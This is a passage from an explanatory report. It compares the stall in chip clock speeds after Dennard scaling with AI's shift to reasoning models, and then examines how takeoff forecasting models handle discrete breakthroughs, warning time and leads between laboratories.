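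Because clock speed and performance had long risen together, the flat clock speeds make the stall in performance look bigger than it was. In Preshing's data, a 1.87 GHz Core 2 Duo from mid-2006 was 41 percent faster on a single thread than a 3.2 GHz Intel Pentium 4 from early 2004, because designers had found ways to do more in each cycle. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) fits a statistical model to 9,161 results from 2017 to 2024. In that model, the full range of clock speeds is associated with a performance difference of only about 22 percent, compared with about a factor of two for the range of memory bandwidth (how fast data reaches the processor).

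### What engineers did with the extra transistors

Transistor counts kept rising. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and AMD's Epyc had 19 billion in 2017, according to Rupp's *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*. That is a doubling every two years for 46 years, including more than a decade after Dennard scaling ended, but Hennessy and Patterson date the end of Moore's law to about 2015. The disagreement is partly about what counts as one chip, since the Epyc combined four pieces of silicon in a single package.

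In May 2004 Intel cancelled its latest single-core project to concentrate on chips with several cores, each able to run its own program. *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends*, a teaching note from Gustavus Adolphus College, explains why with simple arithmetic. While Dennard scaling held, each generation doubled the number of transistors and made switching 2.8 times more energy-efficient. Engineers could make the clock 1.4 times faster and use the extra transistors to do 1.4 times as much work per cycle, so performance doubled.

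Later generations of chips still doubled the number of transistors, but energy efficiency only doubled as well, so the extra transistors used up the gain and left no power for a faster clock. Using those transistors to build one larger core would have made it only 1.4 times as fast as the previous core, while two cores could do twice as much work in total.

SPEC (2025) published results that show the trade-off in two servers, each with two AMD processors. One server had 144 cores per processor, with a rated speed of 2.20 GHz, and the other had 48 at 3.65 GHz. The first scored 34 percent higher on total throughput, but each of its cores contributed less than half as much as a core in the second.

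Extra cores help a program only if it can divide its work among them. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up on $n$ cores for a program in which a fraction $p$ of the work can run in parallel:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + \dfrac{p}{n}}$$

For a program that is 90 percent parallel, eight cores give:

$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/8} = \frac{1}{0.2125} \approx 4.7$$

The remaining tenth of the work takes as long as before however many cores the chip has, so the program can never run more than ten times faster. The table extends the calculation, assuming each core is as fast as the original one.

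| Cores | Not parallel | 90% parallel | 99% parallel | Fully parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1× | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 4 | 1× | 3.1× | 3.9× | 4× |
| 8 | 1× | 4.7× | 7.5× | 8× |
| 16 | 1× | 6.4× | 13.9× | 16× |
| 144 | 1× | 9.4× | 59× | 144× |
| Unlimited | 1× | 10× | 100× | no limit |

If each generation doubles the number of cores, a fully parallel program keeps getting faster at the old rate. A program that uses one core gains nothing from the extra ones and depends on the slower improvements described above. Most software in 2004 used only one core, and that year the programmer Herb Sutter warned in an article called *The Free Lunch Is Over* that such software would no longer speed up by itself.

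Rewriting software could make it much faster, but this took work. In one demonstration, engineers made a matrix multiplication written in Python more than 62,000 times as fast by rewriting it and tailoring it to an Intel chip. Using many cores accounted for only a factor of about seven. Climate scientists faced a harder version of the problem. *Climbing down Charney's ladder* describes the change as "slower arithmetic, but more of it" and concludes that researchers can't keep adding detail to their models as before.

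### Graphics processors and accelerators

Graphics processors (GPUs), originally built to draw images, take the same trade much further. They use many simple units that apply the same operation to different data. This suits neural networks, because training one consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which divide easily among thousands of units.

Specialised accelerators give up more flexibility. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, deployed in 2015, ran six of the company's common neural-network tasks about 29 times as fast as a general-purpose processor and did over 80 times as much work for the same energy. These gains applied only to running trained neural networks, and the chip could not have run other software such as a word processor.

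So whether computing stalled depends on the measure. In the table, the clock speeds and core counts per system are averages from Wang and colleagues, whose systems can contain more than one chip. The single-thread growth rates come from Shape of Code.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest figure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed, average system | 319 MHz in the 1995 suite, 2,220 MHz in the 2000 suite | 2,571 MHz in the 2017 suite | Stalled |
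| Single-thread performance, average system | About 26% growth a year in the 1990s | 10.5% a year, 2017–2025 | Slowed |
| Transistors per processor | Doubled about every two years | 19 billion in 2017 | Continued, though experts dispute how well since about 2015 |
| Cores | 1 per system in the 1995 suite | 16.5 per system in the 2017 suite; the AMD EPYC 9825, tested in 2025, has 144 | Sped up |

In 2011 the National Research Council warned that the source of forty years of growth in computing was "now in considerable danger". The warning was sound for ordinary programs, but compute for the largest AI training runs grew about fourfold a year throughout the following decade as developers bought more GPUs and accelerators. The end of Dennard scaling did not prevent this growth, because training could use chips with many slow units.

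### How far the comparison with AI goes

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) compares today's language models to microprocessors when clock speeds stopped rising. It argues that the energy needed to run ever larger models is a similar limit, which will force developers to replace single large models with combinations of different ones.

The resemblance is loose, because Dennard's problem was heat from a fixed small area, and a developer can spread a large model over more chips. The paper gives the example of a model with 405 billion parameters, which it says requires power on the scale of a data centre. But Meta released a compressed version of its model of that size that fits on a single server. Larger models do cost more to run, and customers may refuse to pay, but cheaper chips or better software can ease this limit on demand.

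A closer parallel is that in both cases a successor was available before the old method failed. Computers with several processors had existed for decades, and IBM was selling a chip with two cores by 2001. Researchers had likewise published the components of RL on chains of thought before pretraining gains became hard to see. Neither field had to wait for a missing invention, and neither new method put overall performance many years ahead of trend. This fits the smooth view, but only for fields that already have a successor available.

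Multicore chips helped most existing programs less than faster clocks had, and designers adopted them because they had little choice. AI developers, by contrast, turned to reasoning models partly because, as Transformer reports, these offered comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost of more pretraining. General capability then improved faster than before. In both industries, knowing the successor in advance made a sudden jump less likely but was little help in predicting the pace of progress afterwards.

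Single-thread performance, which most programs relied on, supports the stall view more strongly. Some of the world's richest companies wanted to restore its old growth rate and employed thousands of engineers, but twenty years later they had not succeeded. Money and a strong incentive were enough to keep total throughput growing, because companies could add more cores instead.

The gains were also uneven in both industries. Parallel programs benefited most from extra cores, while reasoning training has helped most with mathematics and programming. However, the owner of an old program had to rewrite it to use more cores, whereas the owner of an application built on a language model can often switch to a better model with a small change and pay more for longer answers.

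The chip industry's problem was also easier to foresee, because the minimum value of $S$ follows from the temperature and the charge of an electron. Dennard and colleagues identified the obstacle thirty years before it stopped clock speeds from rising. A pretraining scaling law is a curve fitted to past results, and nobody has derived a point at which it must fail. OpenAI's base models improved quickly in 2026 after a period that looked flat. A flat stretch in pretraining is therefore much weaker evidence of a permanent limit than flat clock speeds were.

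Chipmakers also planned together, using an industry roadmap to show equipment suppliers and rival manufacturers what the next generations of chips should look like. Its 2002 update listed clock speeds as far ahead as 2016, according to the sources for *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart of past and expected speeds. Later editions pushed back the expected dates for smaller transistors by three and then five years, but the shared plan still let many companies prepare for the same change at the same time. The last edition appeared in 2015, when only four companies could still make the most advanced chips, down from 19 when the reports began. AI laboratories have no comparable roadmap and keep most of their training methods secret, so outsiders may get less warning of a change.

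For anyone who expects a jump in AI progress, the most important difference between chips and AI is manufacturing. Factories have to make chips with a better design and customers have to buy them, which spreads the improvement over years. A better training method can run on computers that are already installed. The chip industry had no equivalent of this compute overhang, so its smooth change of method is only weak evidence that AI would change methods as smoothly.

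## What discrete discoveries change in forecasts of AI takeoff

Forecasters who model AI takeoff usually average past discoveries into a steady rate of software progress. They rarely represent a new training method as a separate event.

### Software as a smooth input

Most takeoff models borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed for innovation in general. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI:

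$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $\dot{A}$ is how fast it rises, and $L$ is the amount of research labour. If $\beta$ is positive, each further percentage gain in efficiency takes more work than the last. More research makes efficiency rise faster, but the equation can't produce several years without progress followed by a sudden jump.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built an early takeoff model on this idea. It combines hardware and software in one quantity, the effective compute of the largest training run:

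$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software} \times \text{operations per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent}$$

Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produces about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. He expected this spending to grow about 25 percent a year once investors recognised AI's potential, so software would improve by about 31 percent a year.

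Davidson measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He guessed that the second needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. Human investment alone would close that gap in about eight years. In a fuller simulation, where AI also speeds up research and the economy, takeoff lasted about five years with his best-guess settings and a median of about three years across 10,000 runs with varied settings.

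A new paradigm has no place in these simulations. Davidson says explicitly that AGI arrives in his framework through improving and scaling existing approaches. He allowed for jumps separately, putting about 6 percent on a discontinuity of more than ten years of progress around the human range. He then adjusted the simulated results by judgement:

| Percentile | Simulated takeoff, in years | Davidson's own forecast, in years |
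|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |

The median takeoff forecast hardly changed, but the range widened at both ends. Most of the change at the fast end comes from possible jumps in AI progress, while the change at the slow end reflects practical delays, such as gathering data and putting AI to use.

### Where later models leave room for a discovery

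The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *AI Futures Model* in 2025. The model extrapolates METR's time horizons and adjusts them for changes in compute, staff and AI's own help with research. It also tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. All of these quantities change smoothly in the model.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, asked whether the model should represent new paradigms as a yearly chance that the trend's slope changes. He left the question open, but his calculations show how much the slope can matter. If time horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, his other settings imply that AI could replace a project's entire coding staff in 2034. With the shorter doubling time of about four months seen since developers began to scale up RL, the date is 2030. He suspected that this pace would not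 last once RL became expensive.

Kokotajlo kept his median forecast for AGI unchanged but widened the range in both directions. He gave about a 9 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and a 6 percent chance that it would still not exist in 2050. Uncertainty about new paradigms was one of several reasons for the wider range. He considered continual learning (learning on the job) and learning from less data the two most plausible gaps in present methods. But he thought AI might automate most AI research without either, and that such paradigm shifts would soon follow. In that case the acceleration would lead to the discoveries, so forecasters wouldn't need to wait for a discovery before expecting progress to accelerate.

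In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden simulate progress after AI has automated AI research. They attribute half of recent progress to software, which includes techniques like those behind o1, so a discovery the size of reasoning models is already part of the average. They conclude that a year of progress could easily be more than three times as fast as the recent pace, and possibly more than ten times, but not thirty times "absent a major paradigm shift", which they don't simulate.

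### Adding one tenfold gain

An invented example shows what these models omit. A milestone requires 10,000 times today's effective compute, and compute growth is the only steady source of progress. At some random date, a discovery multiplies effective compute by ten, once. If compute grows by a factor of $g$ a year, the discovery can bring the milestone forward by at most:

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln g} \text{ years}$$

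That is 1.4 years if compute grows fivefold each year and 3.3 years if it only doubles. The probabilities in the table are based on a constant average rate of one discovery per decade.

| | Fivefold growth | Twofold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone without the discovery | Year 5.7 | Year 13.3 |
| Milestone with an early discovery | Year 4.3 | Year 10.0 |
| Chance that the discovery is early enough for the full benefit | 35% | 63% |
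| Chance that it comes later and reaches the milestone at once | 9% | 10% |
| Chance that it comes too late to affect the date | 56% | 26% |

With fivefold growth in compute, the median date stays at year 5.7 because the discovery will probably come too late to help, though the early end of the range moves 1.4 years earlier. With twofold growth, the discovery has more time to arrive, and the median moves the full 3.3 years earlier. The discovery is equally powerful in both cases, but it saves more years when compute grows slowly.

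A discovery that raises the growth rate can bring the milestone forward more than a one-off gain does. If a discovery in year 3 turned fivefold annual growth into 25-fold, the milestone would arrive in year 4.4, about the same time as with the one-off gain. If it turned twofold annual growth into fourfold, the milestone would arrive in year 8.1, almost two years earlier than with the one-off gain.

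A trend fitted to past software progress already includes discoveries at their average rate, so forecasters who add another would count some of them twice. They could instead attribute part of the existing trend to occasional large jumps. If effective compute grows about 3.2-fold every year, the 10,000-fold increase takes eight years. If it grows only 2.5-fold a year, but discoveries that each multiply it by ten arrive at random about once a decade, average progress on a logarithmic scale is the same and the median wait is 7.5 years. However, the increase has about a 10 percent chance of happening within 5.3 years and a 37 percent chance of taking the full ten. This is the clearest case in which discoveries widen the range without moving the median much.

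Errors in the smooth inputs have so far changed forecasts more than a discrete tenfold gain would. AI Futures Project reports that Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and updating those inputs gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. AI Futures Project also reports that Kokotajlo's forecast for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter. A tenfold gain would move a milestone by about the same amount if compute were growing fivefold a year.

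### Near the automation of research

So far the discovery has only shifted the path. It can also change the speed of later progress if better AI does more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues represent this feedback with one number, $\mathcal{E}$. With outside inputs such as human labour and compute fixed, a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency makes the yearly improvement $\mathcal{E}$ percent larger. A tenfold gain therefore multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by:

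$$10^{\mathcal{E}-1}$$

| Strength of the feedback, $\mathcal{E}$ | Growth rate after a tenfold gain |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63× |
| 1.0 | 1× |
| 1.2 | 1.58× |

Progress gradually slows below 1 unless people add more labour or compute, but above 1 it accelerates by itself, and the same discovery both raises the path and makes it steeper. The calculation holds $\mathcal{E}$ fixed and treats the discovery as an ordinary rise in efficiency. A new paradigm might open up many easy improvements, and growth would then be faster than the table shows.

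Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra ECI point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and is rising. The fitted gap between reasoning and other models in September 2024 was 4.7 points. A jump of that size would raise research productivity by about 50 percent at 9 percent per point, or about 93 percent at 15 percent per point.

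A discovery could also strengthen the feedback, for example by giving AI better research taste. In the AI Futures model's median case, if taste were the only thing improving after full automation, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20 percent longer than the last, and ten doublings would take 26 times as long as the first. If a new method made each doubling 10 percent shorter than the last, ten would take 6.5 times as long as the first. Doublings already get shorter in about 38 percent of the AI Futures Project's simulations, so a fairly modest discovery might move a borderline case from lengthening doublings to shortening ones.

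The closest that Cunningham and colleagues' equations come to uneven progress is what they call "growth spurts", which don't depend on a breakthrough. They consider it very likely that AI will improve some parts of model training faster than others. Progress then speeds up until the neglected parts hold it back. If two necessary processes have efficiencies $A_1$ and $A_2$, and their compute costs add, overall efficiency is:

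$$A = \frac{1}{1/A_1 + 1/A_2}$$

If both processes start with an efficiency of 1, a discovery that makes the first ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency by a factor of only 1.8, because the second still uses as many resources as before. If AI has already made the second process 100 times as efficient, the same discovery raises overall efficiency by a factor of 9.2. A spurt of progress that seems to have run out can therefore make the effect of a later discovery unusually large.

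GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises another paper from September 2026, whose contributors include Geoffrey Hinton and Jakub Pachocki. It describes a possible intelligence explosion in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less, because companies could run the equivalent of millions of AI researchers where only thousands of people work today. The summary discusses diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate, but not new paradigms. It also cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 percent of the company's internal AI R&D in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. If that measure is a fair guide, a discovery now would affect the pace of research much more than reasoning models did in 2024.

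### Warning time and leads over rivals

People outside a laboratory can follow its compute to some extent, because chips and data centres are hard to hide, but they may see no sign of a new method until the laboratory uses it. In the tenfold example, a discovery in the last 1.4 years before the milestone is expected, or the last 3.3 years if growth is slower, takes AI past the milestone at once, sooner than compute forecasts implied.

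A long delay before AGI wouldn't necessarily give people more warning at the end. Kokotajlo suspects that takeoff could then be extremely fast, because a lot of compute would have accumulated. He also expects the first methods that reach AGI to use compute inefficiently, leaving large efficiency gains for researchers to find soon afterwards.

Quick imitation limits how long one laboratory can benefit alone. Three rivals matched or passed o1-preview within six months of its release. If they could do the same with a tenfold discovery, its owner would lose the advantage within six months, even though the gain was worth 1.4 or 3.3 years of compute growth. Kokotajlo doesn't expect any company to build up as large a lead as the fictional leader in *AI 2027*. Outsiders would also be less surprised, because they would learn of the method within months and could prepare for stronger versions.

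But six months may be long enough if AI has already automated research. At ten times the recent pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. Davidson and Houlden give about a 40 percent chance that AI will compress at least three years of progress into four months or less after full automation, and about a 10 percent chance that it will compress at least ten years into that time. GovAI warns that an intelligence explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones. The leader could use the new method to develop a better successor before anyone else had copied it, so a rival that copied the original method would still be behind.

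OpenAI's rivals could also study o1-preview because it had been released. A laboratory that could use a discovery to speed up its own research would have less reason to sell access to it, so rivals would have less to imitate. The discovery could still spread if staff left for other companies, and several laboratories might be working on the same idea. While people still direct most AI research, quick imitation probably limits a laboratory's lead considerably. It limits the lead less as research speeds up, unless rivals also learn to copy faster.

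Quick imitation reduces the danger that one company gains a decisive lead, but it also spreads a powerful method sooner, which leaves governments less time to prepare for its widespread use. GovAI proposes placing auditors inside leading companies and requiring them to report how much of their research AI does, how fast it is progressing and how they divide their research spending. These reports might reveal a discovery's effects before a company released a product, though they couldn't predict the discovery itself.
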